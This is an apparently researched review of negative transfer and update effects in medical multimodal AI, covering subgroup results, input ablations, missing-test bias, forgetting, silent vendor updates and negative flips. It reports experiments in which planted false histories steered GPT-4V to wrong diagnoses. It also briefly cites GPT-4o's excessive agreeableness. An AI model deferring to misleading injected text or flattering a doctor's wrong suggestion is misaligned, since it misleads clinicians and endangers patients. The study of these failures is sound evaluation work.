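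*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (Tu, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) trained Google's Med-PaLM M on 14 tasks at once and compared it with the best published specialist models on 12 of them. Med-PaLM M beat the specialists on five. This counts the best result from three model sizes on each task, so no single size necessarily beat them on all five.

In one experiment, Tu and colleagues also isolated the effect of adding a task. They retrained the 84-billion-parameter version without chest X-ray classification and tested how well it wrote X-ray reports. The version trained on both tasks scored 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points higher on all nine measures of report quality, which they present as positive transfer.

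The same experiment had a less favourable result for classification. The model trained on classification had a better AUROC than the model that had never trained on it (78.4% against 73.9%), but a lower F1 averaged over five conditions (36.8% against 44.0%). Tu and colleagues take the 44.0% as a sign that learning to write reports teaches a model to detect abnormalities. But direct training also made the yes-or-no answers worse, even though it improved the ranking of patients. The experiment is weak evidence for transfer in either direction, because it compared only one model of each kind and report quality improved by a point or less.

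### Medical language models that trail ordinary classifiers

A model can benefit from joint training and still perform worse than a conventional network trained for one task. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 open medical models with 23 conventional image classifiers. The medical models accept images and answer in text, and they have about 2 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each one on three tasks: classifying breast ultrasound images, diagnosing COVID-19 from CT, and detecting pneumonia on children's chest X-rays. The medical models struggled to match even the average classifier.

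To find where the models lost information, Zhu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the features inside each layer. If a classifier can identify the disease from one layer's features but not from a later layer's, the information was lost between those layers. They found the main weaknesses in the image encoder and the language model, while the module connecting the two mattered less. The accuracy of the final written answer also often differed from that of a classifier trained on the last layer's features.

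Much of the deficit seems to come from training the image encoder inside a model that learns by predicting text. Zhu and colleagues took the encoders out of two of the models and trained them as ordinary classifiers, with a loss that directly penalises a wrong class. On the chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 88.3% for one encoder and from 70.0% to 85.2% for the other. The gains on breast ultrasound were smaller, at 3.3 and 4.0 points.

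This is evidence about the training objective and the design, not about negative transfer, because Zhu and colleagues did not train the same model with and without another modality or task. Their closest comparison is between medical models and the general models they were built from, with both fine-tuned on the target data. The extra medical training changed average accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.4 points. The breast and COVID-19 datasets have fewer than 800 images each, so differences this small mean little. The three tasks also involve common diseases, so average accuracy on them does not measure performance on rare conditions.

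Dai and colleagues report a wider gap. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-Med, another medical model that answers in text, had an average accuracy of 55.5%, against 87.7% for the joint image encoder. But these figures are probably not comparable, because accuracy seems to have been calculated differently for the two kinds of model. On a set of retinal photographs with five grades of disease, LLaVA-Med had an accuracy of 49.2% and one of the image encoders 79.7%, yet both had exactly the sensitivity and specificity of a model that gives every photograph the same grade. If 49.2% of the photographs are graded correctly, scoring each grade as a separate yes-or-no question gives an accuracy of 79.7%. LLaVA-Med had much lower average sensitivity than the joint encoder (0.289 against 0.537), so it was probably still worse, but by less than 32 points.

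### Patient subgroups: a gap is not a loss

To detect a loss, meaning a fall in one group's performance after a change to the model, researchers need results for the same group with and without the change. Comparing two groups under one model only reveals a gap between them. For example, a study may find that a multimodal model is less accurate for Hispanic patients than for other patients, but that gap may have been just as wide before developers added a modality.

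*Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such results. The study used chest X-rays to distinguish two types of heart failure that need different treatment, one in which the heart pumps out a smaller share of its blood than normal with each beat and one in which that share is preserved. The data cover 3,853 hospital admissions. One model used the X-ray alone. The other averaged that model's prediction with one based on the patient's age, sex, race and other illnesses. The table shows the AUROC for each group.

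| Group | X-ray alone | X-ray and patient data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.654 | 0.758 | +0.104 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.712 | −0.065 |
| White | 0.647 | 0.736 | +0.089 |
| Up to 65 years | 0.737 | 0.849 | +0.112 |
| 65 to 80 years | 0.574 | 0.656 | +0.082 |
| Over 80 years | 0.654 | 0.769 | +0.115 |
| Women | 0.628 | 0.730 | +0.102 |
| Men | 0.600 | 0.724 | +0.124 |

The gap between Black and White patients shrank from 0.130 to 0.024, partly because results got worse for Black patients, for whom the model had originally worked better. Shu and colleagues present this narrowing as a gain in fairness. The gap between the best and worst age groups widened from 0.163 to 0.193, although results improved for all three age groups. Anyone who judged the change by gaps alone would approve of it for race and object to it for age, even though Black patients were the only group whose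 measured results fell.

That fall may not be real. Black patients made up 15% of the data, which would mean only about 50 in the test set. The 95% confidence interval for their AUROC ran from 0.635 to 0.886 before the addition and from 0.557 to 0.843 after it. Their sensitivity stayed at about 90%. Shu and colleagues also averaged the outputs of two separate models that shared no weights, so any loss would come from the extra input, not from negative transfer within a backbone.

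They also repeated the analysis without race as an input. The AUROC for Black patients was then 0.740, slightly higher than with race included but still below the X-ray model's 0.777. For White patients it dropped to 0.682, and for all patients to 0.694. Including race therefore raised the overall AUROC and narrowed the gap between the two groups. Because the test set had so few Black patients, the difference in their AUROC with and without race is also uncertain.

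The choice of fairness measure can make added modalities appear harmful. In *The Multimodal Paradox*, Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025) added modalities one at a time to models for emergency patients. On one dataset, where the models predicted hospital admission, overall performance rose with each addition, but so did the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of White and non-White patients that a model flags, correctly or not. On a second dataset, where the models predicted admission to intensive care, Sampath and colleagues report that both performance and fairness improved.

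The X-ray model's poor performance explains much of the first result. Its AUROC was 0.513, close to guessing, and it predicted admission for practically every patient in both groups. A model that flags everyone has perfect demographic parity and a sensitivity of 100%. As it gets better at identifying who needs admission, it flags fewer patients, and a gap will appear if the two groups differ in how often they need admission. The widening gap is therefore weak evidence that the added modalities harmed anyone.

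Other comparisons found little change. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025), adding modalities improved predictions of death in hospital and length of stay, while fairness measures stayed stable. Predictions were less accurate for older patients, for Hispanic patients in the case of death, and for Asian patients in the case of length of stay, but these are gaps between patient groups rather than losses caused by adding modalities. *MultiFair* (2025), a study of fairness in medical classification, reports sensitivities for the two sexes of 45.7% and 44.6% with one modality and 45.4% and 44.3% with several. These changes are well within the uncertainty of the multimodal figures.

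How developers combine modalities can also affect subgroups. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) describes a model that weights each type of health-record data partly by how fairly it performs across race, age and insurance status. This gave more even results than equal weights did. But results can become more even through gains in one group or losses in another, as they did for Shu and colleagues, so this doesn't show whether every group benefited.

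The clearest evidence that added training data can harm a group comes from models that use a single modality. *When More is Less* (2023) compared chest X-ray models trained on data from one hospital with models trained on data from two. It grouped patients by hospital and by whether they had the disease, then measured accuracy in the worst-performing of the four groups. Adding the second hospital's images sometimes lowered that accuracy.

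They propose that the cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Suppose 40% of the X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia but only 5% of those from hospital B. A model trained on both can improve its average performance by recognising which hospital took the image, for example from the scanner's contrast. It will then tend to miss pneumonia at hospital B and raise false alarms at hospital A. The researchers found that balancing the data between hospitals could also do more harm than good. Joint training across modalities could create the same problem whenever a condition is much more common in one source of data than in another.

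Few studies could detect such a loss in a multimodal model. According to the review *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, most studies in the field report overall performance but no subgroup results. Kaiser et al., Dai et al. and Tu et al. changed what a model was trained on, but they reported results by disease, dataset or task, not by patient group. Shu et al. and Sampath et al. reported results by patient group, but their experiments changed the inputs as well as the training, or instead of it.

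Testing subgroups for negative transfer also requires data from patients who rarely appear in multimodal collections. *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, a review of cancer research, calls this problem "modality-access bias". Advanced scans and genetic profiles are more common in well-funded hospitals, so patients with complete data are disproportionately those with good access to care. The review warns that a model trained on such patients at a major cancer centre could perform well overall but much worse at community hospitals, where genetic profiles are scarce and scanning methods differ.

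## When does giving the model more inputs make its answer worse?

An extra input can make a model's answer worse if the input is misleading or if the model weighs it badly against its other evidence. In experiments that change only the inputs and not the model's weights, researchers have found examples of both, but removing an input harms results more often than it helps.

### Text that overrides the image

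The most striking examples come from models that read text alongside an image. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4V Turbo on 945 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each with five possible answers. The model answered 37% correctly from the image alone, 48% from the text alone and 63% from both, so each input helped on average.

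The benefit of combining image and text depended on how informative the text was. Some quizzes contain only a request for the diagnosis, while others describe the patient at length. GPT-4V Turbo did no better with both inputs than with the image alone when the texts were least informative, and no better than with the text alone when they were most informative. All four models in this comparison were more accurate on quizzes with longer texts, though those quizzes may also have differed in other ways.

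Buckley and colleagues then added false text to the 348 quizzes that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone, so its starting accuracy was 100% by selection. Accuracy fell to 27% when the text said a colleague suspected a diagnosis that was in fact wrong, and to 6.8% when it gave an invented patient history that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. The model's answers varied between runs, so accuracy would probably have fallen slightly on a repeat without false text, but not to 6.8%.

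Most of the errors matched the false text. When given the colleague's suggestion, the model chose the suggested diagnosis in 68% of its answers and another wrong diagnosis in only 5.2%. When given the invented history, it most often chose the disease that the history suggested.

Genuine images can also fail to help. Another part of the study tested GPT-4V and GPT-4V Turbo on 69 long NEJM case reports. Adding the images to the written case either made no difference or lowered the share of cases in which the model included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities. One physician did all the grading, and both models are now several generations old.

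How much a model's accuracy seems to depend on the image also varies with the questions. Gu (2025) found that removing images cut accuracy sharply on NEJM cases but barely changed it on *JAMA* cases. When given only the text of 175 NEJM questions that require the image, most models still scored above the 20% expected from guessing.

### Removing one input at a time

In *VT-Bench*, Jia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models that combine an image with a table row of data about the same case, such as a patient's age and laboratory values. To remove an input, they replaced its features with the average features from the training set and left the model's weights unchanged. They expressed each input's contribution as a share. If replacing the image raises the error by 0.01 and replacing the table data raises it by 0.03, the image contributes 25% and the table data 75%. A negative share means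 the model did better without that input.

Their results cover 132 removals, one for each combination of six models, 11 datasets and two inputs. Removing an input improved the result in 23 of them, including 17 of the 72 on the six clinical datasets.

| Clinical dataset | Removals that helped (of 12) | Models affected (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 7 | 4 |
| Heart attack | 4 | 3 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 2 |
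| Skin cancer | 2 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 2 | 1 |
| Length of hospital stay | 0 | 0 |

Respiratory rate is the oddest case. For three models, removing either input improved the prediction, yet removing both made it far worse. The typical error averaged 19.2 across models with neither input, while these three had errors of 9.2 to 9.7 with both. Each input therefore carried useful information that the models failed to combine. (Jia and colleagues' text counts five affected models on this dataset, but their table shows four.)

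The shares don't measure the size of an improvement. One model's table data had a share of −100% on the heart-attack dataset only because removing the image changed nothing, so the improvement could have been tiny. Another model classified just 4% of breast cancer cases correctly with both inputs, far worse than guessing among four classes, so almost any change would have helped it.

The results also depend on which neutral value replaces an input. On three of the datasets, Jia and colleagues tried other values, such as all zeros, and the sign of an input's contribution matched the original result only 63.4% of the time. For one model that rated photographs of faces, the image's share went from +80% with the average to −94% with zeros. The count of 23 is therefore rough, and a negative share for a single model and dataset is weak evidence.

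### Using an input and having trained on it

Jia and colleagues call these cases negative transfer, but removing an input from a finished model doesn't measure the effect of having trained on it. Suppose a model trained on X-rays and patient records has an AUROC of 0.78 with both inputs, and 0.65 when a tester blanks the records. A model trained in the same way on X-rays alone has an AUROC of 0.80. The full effect of adding the records then has two parts:

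0.78 − 0.80 = (0.78 − 0.65) + (0.65 − 0.80) = 0.13 − 0.15 = −0.02

The ablation, a test that removes one part, measures only the first bracket. It shows that the finished model makes good use of the records, although a hospital would do slightly better with the model that never had them. The second bracket includes both any damage from modality competition and the effect of the model's lack of practice at working without records, so it isn't a clean measure of harm from training.

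Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Loud or Silent?*. They blanked inputs in one trained model to learn what a product already in use does when an input is missing. Retraining would have shown how good a model built for one input can be. Their model uses an ECG and an echocardiogram (an ultrasound recording of the heart) to estimate the ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out.

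With both inputs, the model's average error in estimating ejection fraction was 10.3 percentage points. The error rose to 18.6 without the echocardiogram and to 15.1 without the ECG. The second rise is surprisingly large, because doctors routinely measure ejection fraction from the echocardiogram alone. Bui and colleagues had trained the model only on complete pairs, so part of the rise probably comes from its unfamiliarity with blank inputs. Without the ECG, the AUROC for detecting a low ejection fraction fell only from 0.766 to 0.750, which suggests that the blank input shifted the estimates more than it changed their ranking. These figures come from a single run on 245 test cases.

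Training with missing data doesn't remove the problem. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained and tested six model designs on nine datasets, with the same rate of missing data in training and testing. Losing a whole input still lowered AUROC more than gaps within an input did on seven of the nine datasets. On one ECG dataset, filling in the missing data with a generative model raised AUROC when recordings had gaps but lowered it when whole leads (the separate channels of an ECG) were absent.

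### When a missing test carries information

In hospitals, a missing test result often reflects a doctor's judgement, and a model can learn from it. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, studied an early-warning score that predicts death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within six hours. Several of them work for AITRICS, the company behind the score. Their data cover 6,039 hospital stays, 217 of which included such an event.

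Lactate, a blood test, was missing in over 80% of the stays without an event but in only 7% of those with one. By these figures, at least 14% of the stays with a lactate result included an event, compared with at most 0.4% of those without. This difference doesn't depend on the lactate value. Sim and colleagues also built two experimental models to isolate the effect. One used only vital signs and age and had an AUROC of 0.831. The other also used a yes-or-no flag for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the test results, and had an AUROC of 0.849.

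The company's score normally fills in a normal value for any test nobody ordered. Sim and colleagues replaced these values with random ones, drawn from the range seen in tested patients with the same outcome. Although every added value was plausible, the AUROC fell from 0.918 to about 0.88, below the 0.896 the score achieved with vital signs and age alone. The average score rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100 for patients without an event, but hardly changed for those with one. This is probably because doctors test the patients they worry about, so results from tested patients make untested ones look sicker than they are.

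Assuming that a missing test result is normal is reasonable only if a doctor saw no need for the test. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a study of lactate testing in patients with sepsis, argues that this practice probably introduces bias. If the test is missing because a ward was short of staff, a score that makes this assumption will treat a patient who needed the test as one who didn't. The score could also become less accurate in a hospital that starts testing everyone, even with the same weights.

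Some patients are more likely to have such gaps. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* found fewer test orders for female, Black and publicly insured patients in a large set of US intensive-care records, though medical differences between the groups may explain some of this. According to the review *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, White patients in intensive care had their blood pressure and oxygen levels checked more often than Black and Hispanic patients. Another review, *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, notes that patients treated in poorly resourced settings are more likely to have incomplete records. It also notes that accuracy on complete test data tends to overstate performance in routine care.

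Testing a model only on complete data can leave out most patients. Bui and colleagues started with 6,324 echocardiogram studies from patients who also had an ECG on file. Only 1,678 of these studies had an ECG within 24 hours, so requiring a matched pair excluded almost three-quarters of them.

There is little evidence on how missing inputs affect different patient groups. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* compared an early-warning system's performance in 24,359 patients, some with many other illnesses and some with few, and found it consistent despite different patterns of missing tests. Sampath and colleagues removed inputs at random from their emergency-care models and report that both performance and fairness declined, even when they removed only 10% or 20%. But random removal affects all groups equally often, so it probably understates the harm to groups that lack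 inputs more often in practice.

### Ablation tests for each intended use

A manufacturer can run most input tests without retraining the model. The manufacturer needs separate results for each intended use, because a model may depend on the ECG for one diagnosis and ignore it for another.

The basic test is to score the model on the same patients under each combination of inputs that occurs in practice. An overall average can hide a decline in one group. Shu and colleagues found that adding patient data raised the overall AUROC while the measured AUROC for Black patients fell. The results should therefore cover each combination and subgroup, with separate counts of the answers that an input corrects and those it makes wrong.

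It also matters whether anyone would notice the errors. Bui and colleagues call an error loud if the prediction lies close to the decision threshold, where a doctor might look again, and silent if it lies far on the wrong side. If the threshold is an ejection fraction of 40% and a patient's true value is 35%, an estimate of 42% would be a loud error and an estimate of 60% would be a silent one. In their simulated data, the echocardiogram was about three times as valuable as the ECG, yet about 31% of the errors caused by losing either one were silent. An input's importance therefore doesn't predict how noticeable the errors from losing it will be.

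Anyone who tests a model by replacing one of its inputs has to choose the replacement carefully. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, then replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. After the replacement, three models that normally used the image said "no" whenever they didn't decline to answer. These answers would count as correct for patients without the finding. A manufacturer should therefore test with whatever its product gives the model when an input is missing, such as a blank, an average or an assumed normal value.

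Swapping in another patient's image avoids this problem because the model still receives a real X-ray. For each question a model had answered correctly, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray once with one that had the same correct answer and once with one that had the opposite answer. A model that uses the image properly should change its answer only after the opposite-answer swap. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model from Google, changed 53.5% of its answers after the opposite-answer swap and 23.9% after the same-answer swap. For the general-purpose Mistral-Small-4-119B, the figures were 15.0% and 13.6%, so its changes had little to do with what the X-ray showed. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question.

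On at least one set of questions, accuracy would not have revealed these failures. All the X-rays in that set showed the finding in question, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A language model that received only the text scored 91.8%, higher than every model that used both text and image. A text-only model and a constant answer are easy baselines to run for any intended use that combines images with text.

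Two further tests cover wrong inputs and inputs that are missing for a reason. To test for misleading text, the manufacturer can pair a scan with a false history, as Buckley and colleagues did, or with another patient's notes. To test realistic gaps, it can remove inputs to match the patterns of missing data in each subgroup. *Handling Incomplete Multimodal Data in ASD Diagnosis*, an autism study, simulated the loss of brain scans for all children under 12, who often can't lie still in the scanner, and separately for all female participants. Patients who lacked the input to begin with should be tested separately, because they may differ from patients whose data the tester removed.

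The manufacturer must also compare the model with one trained without the extra modality to find out whether training on it did harm. The comparison should include patients who lack that input, because joint training can still harm them and they get no benefit from the input itself.

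## How does an update in one domain change behaviour in another?

An update for one use can change behaviour in another if both depend on the same weights, the same instructions and documents, or the same supplier's model. The model may become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in the other use. Its scores may shift, so that an old alert threshold flags too many patients or too few. Its output style may change, so that a doctor or another program misreads a correct answer. The clearest measurements in medicine show shifted scores in products whose overall accuracy hardly changed.

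### From new skin images to a chest X-ray alert

Suppose an imaging model has one shared backbone and a separate output head for each specialty. Its developers retrain the backbone and the dermatology head on new dermatology images. They don't change the chest X-ray head or the threshold above which it alerts a radiologist.

The X-ray head computes a score from the backbone's features:

old score = w·h + b

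Here h is the list of features for one patient's X-ray, and w and b are the head's own weights. Retraining changes the features from h to h′, so the same X-ray now gets a different score:

new score = old score + w·(h′ − h)

In joint training, progress on the X-ray data can offset a conflicting dermatology gradient. When the model trains on dermatology data without X-rays, a small step changes the X-ray loss by about −η gX·gD, where η is the learning rate and gX and gD are the gradients of the X-ray and dermatology losses. The X-ray loss therefore rises whenever the two gradients point even slightly against each other. If the model had already learned X-rays well, gX starts close to zero and the first steps do little harm. But as the weights move away from the values that suited X-rays, there is no X-ray data to correct them.

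The table shows two possible results for four invented patients, with an alert threshold of 0.50.

| Patient | Old score | If every score falls by 0.10 | If scores shift unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pneumonia | 0.62 (alert) | 0.52 (alert) | 0.47 |
| B, pneumonia | 0.54 (alert) | 0.44 | 0.58 (alert) |
| C, healthy | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.55 (alert) |
| D, healthy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

If every score falls by 0.10, the model misses patient B but still ranks both pneumonia patients above both healthy ones. The AUROC stays at 1, and lowering the threshold to 0.40 restores the original classifications. The uneven shift makes the model worse at distinguishing pneumonia patients from healthy ones. The AUROC falls to 0.75, and no threshold can flag both pneumonia patients without also flagging patient C. The number of alerts is still two, so a hospital that counted only alerts would not detect the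 change.

This is an example of what Sculley and colleagues called "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in 2015. They pointed out that even correcting a model can do damage. If its output is miscalibrated, a second model that uses that output will have learned to compensate, so a silent fix to the first model makes the second one wrong. An X-ray head may likewise have adapted to a flaw in the backbone that the dermatology update removes.

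Keeping the models separate doesn't fully prevent this. Sculley and colleagues note that when a system combines several models' predictions, improving one model can make the combined result worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with the other models' errors.

### When an old threshold meets new scores

CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis (TB). Each screening programme chooses a threshold and tests the sputum of people who score above it. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compares three successive versions on the same 9,912 X-rays from rural South Africa, including 99 from people whose sputum tests had confirmed TB.

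| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 40 | 79.8% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Specificity at threshold 40 | 57.4% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| TB cases missed at threshold 40 | 20 | 11 | 33 |
| Share of people sent for a sputum test at threshold 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| Threshold that best matches a radiologist's sensitivity | 40 | 47 | 20 |

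The AUROCs did not differ significantly, but a programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would have missed three times as many cases. With the matching thresholds in the last row, each version detects 79 to 82 of the 99 cases, so the additional missed cases come almost entirely from the change in the score scale.

The comparison probably makes version 5 look better than it is. Its scores helped determine who had a sputum test, so people without symptoms who scored low were not counted. CAD4TB also has a single purpose, and its developer did not disclose what had changed between versions. The study therefore shows what happens when scores change under a fixed threshold, whatever the cause, but not how much a dermatology update would change them.

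An update can also raise scores, as a newer version of another TB product did in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (2025). An unchanged threshold would then send more healthy people for testing. The newer version was better overall, but mainly because it had improved for older men who had had TB before. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (2022) found that scores changed a lot between versions of CAD4TB and less between versions of a rival product, qXR. It recommends evaluating each new version as if it were a new product.

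### Fine-tuning for one specialty

Developers often adapt a general medical model to one specialty by training it further on that specialty's data. If this makes the model much worse at something it learned earlier, researchers call the loss catastrophic forgetting. Vassef, Shimgekar and colleagues (2025), in *Route-and-Execute*, measured it in MedGemma, Google's open medical model. They fine-tuned the model on pathology images, then on eye images, and tested it on pathology again. The table gives its accuracy.

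| Pathology task | Original MedGemma | After pathology training | After later eye training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cells (8 types) | 21% | 70.1% | 28% |
| Colorectal tissue (9 types) | 38% | 96% | 21% |
| Breast cancer (yes or no) | 69% | 87% | 32% |

On two of the three tasks, the model did worse than before it had any pathology training. The breast cancer result is odd, because random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. The model may have been giving one answer to nearly every image. It may also have named eye diseases, which would count as wrong even if it could still recognise the cancer. Vassef and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, so it is unclear whether the model lost skill or changed how it answers.

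In *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the opposite order, on eye images and then pathology questions. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. The model still lost over half its accuracy on the first dataset. Freezing the original weights gave little protection because both rounds of training altered the same added matrices, which affect the model's response to every image. A version that sent different inputs through different matrices lost over 20%, and their refinement of that design lost about 5%. *Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports forgetting across five imaging datasets and a method that reduced it by up to 17.58%.

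Such experiments are close to a worst case, since the second round of training includes no data from the first. Vassef and colleagues suggest that training on both specialties together, or mixing some of the old data into the second round, might make a model for several specialties workable.

Fine-tuning may also erode abilities that developers never thought to test. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, nine of them medical, on 1,756 questions about 403 rare diseases. On diagnosis, the best medical model scored 52.0 out of 100 and the best open general-purpose model scored 58.1. On a task that involved relating findings across different types of image, such as a scan and a pathology slide, the best medical score was 27.3 and the best open general-purpose score was 56.6.

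Ning and colleagues call this pattern "capacity dilution" and propose that medical fine-tuning devotes a model's limited capacity to recalling common conditions, leaving less for combining evidence from several images. This explanation is an interpretation, because they compared different finished models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning. The general-purpose model that scored 56.6 has 235 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the medical model that scored 27.3. The general-purpose model also graded the answers on this task, including its own.

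The benchmark allows a fairer comparison between Lingshu, a medical model, and Qwen2.5-VL, the general-purpose model it was built from. It includes both models in two sizes.

| Model | Diagnosis | Relating several images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 46.9 | 21.2 |
| Lingshu, 32 billion parameters | 49.8 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 33.7 | 5.5 |
| Lingshu, 7 billion parameters | 37.9 | 4.0 |

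The drop in the larger pair is consistent with capacity dilution. In the smaller pair, both models were so bad at relating images that their performance had little room to fall. Output style could also explain part of the larger pair's drop. The score averages five yes-or-no ratings, which cover the findings in each type of image, how they relate and what they mean together. A model that had learned to answer briefly could lose points on several of these even if it had understood the images.

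### New instructions, new documents and new suppliers' models

A product's behaviour can change while its model's weights stay the same. Many products built on language models place fixed instructions, called a system prompt, before each question. Many also use retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the question. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), changing the instructions, the search or the documents can alter a regulated product's behaviour without any visible change to its code.

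Suppose a hospital's assistant uses one set of instructions for every specialty, and the dermatology team adds a request for shorter answers. The assistant's chest X-ray reports may also become shorter and leave out normal findings. If another program treats the absence of "no collapsed lung" as missing data, that program may stop working even though the model interprets X-rays as well as before.

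Shared documents create a similar risk, because a retrieved passage written for another specialty could override what the image shows. Buckley and colleagues added false patient histories to picture quizzes and found that text can strongly mislead a model, although they did not test retrieval.

Many manufacturers build on a third-party foundation model, which their software requests by a name or identifier and which the supplier can change without asking them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", where the identifier still refers to the same model but the supplier delivers it differently, from "product drift", where the supplier replaces or removes the model. In either case, earlier test results no longer describe the system in use, and the manufacturer cannot tell this from the results themselves. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model named in a company's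 compliance documents may not be the one its customers receive.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists lower accuracy, more refusals and broken output formats among the possible effects of such updates. It cites a test in which the share of code written by GPT-4 that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that drop came from formatting marks the newer version put around its code, so it reflects a change in style more than a loss of programming skill. A clinical product that extracts a diagnosis code from a model's answer could also fail if an update changed the answer's format.

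A model's style can also affect its users directly. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) cites the period when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable in its chat interface. Such a model might endorse a doctor's wrong suggestion even if it would have given the right diagnosis without that suggestion.

Researchers too can miss these changes when different versions of a model share a name. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) notes that "GPT-4" referred to several versions that behaved materially differently, including on US medical licensing questions. A review that pools studies of "GPT-4" may therefore combine results from different models.

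*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (2026) tested chatbots on the same 12 thyroid cases in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, and some of the new answers agreed less well with clinical guidelines. *Testing the knowledge of artificial intelligence chatbots in pharmacology* (2025) compared seven chatbots over time, and only Gemini got worse on both groups of drugs tested.

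Some of the changes in these comparisons may not come from an update, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently from one hour to the next. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (2026), which used questions for the UK medical licensing exam, lists this as a limitation because the researchers asked each question only once. Asking each version the same question several times would show how much its answers vary without an update.

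### Counting negative flips

Researchers turn the number of negative flips (cases that only the old version got right) into a rate in two ways:

rate over all cases = negative flips ÷ all cases

rate over previously correct cases = negative flips ÷ cases the old version got right

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses the rate over all cases. The rate over only the cases the old version got right is at least as high, and much higher if the old version was often wrong.

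In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial product, on the same 117,709 Norwegian breast screening examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning high risk. The table covers 200 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening round had missed them. A version counts as right if it gave the examination a 10.

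| | New version: 10 | New version: below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: 10 | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Old version: below 10 | 23 | 87 | 110 |
| Total | 89 | 111 | 200 |

The number of interval cancers flagged fell only from 90 to 89, but the new version missed 24 of the 90 that the old one had flagged (27% of those, and 12% of all the interval cancers). A shifted threshold can't explain these changes, because the share of all examinations with a score of 10 barely changed, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

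The update did much better on the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It flagged 58 that the old version had missed and lost 11, which is under 2% of those the old version had flagged. Some of the 24 lost interval cancers may not have been visible at the time, since both radiologists had judged 20 of those examinations normal. If so, the old version's high scores on them may have been partly luck.

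Across both groups, the new version detected 81 cancers that the old one had missed, and missed 35 that the old one had detected. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how much harm each error does. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* that a new error can do more harm than correcting an old one does good, because people learn when they can trust a system and an update may break that expectation. A radiologist who has learned to rely on a product for one kind of tumour may check less carefully for it.

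Negative flips also occur when developers add no new data. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other produces negative flips on 5.2% of all images, or 6.6% of those the first copy got right. Any retraining of the backbone would therefore be likely to cause some negative flips on chest X-rays, even without new dermatology data.

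### Predicting which answers will flip

In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues studied negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong after an update, in a setting much like that of a manufacturer that builds on another company's model. They replaced a language model with its successor and retrained the small task-specific parts in the same way as before. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on a test of choosing how a passage continues rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all answers were negative flips. When Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, accuracy on the same test rose by about 8 points and only 3.09% of answers were negative flips. Average accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change. Training the new task-specific part to follow the old model wherever the new part would otherwise be wrong cut negative flips by up to 40%.

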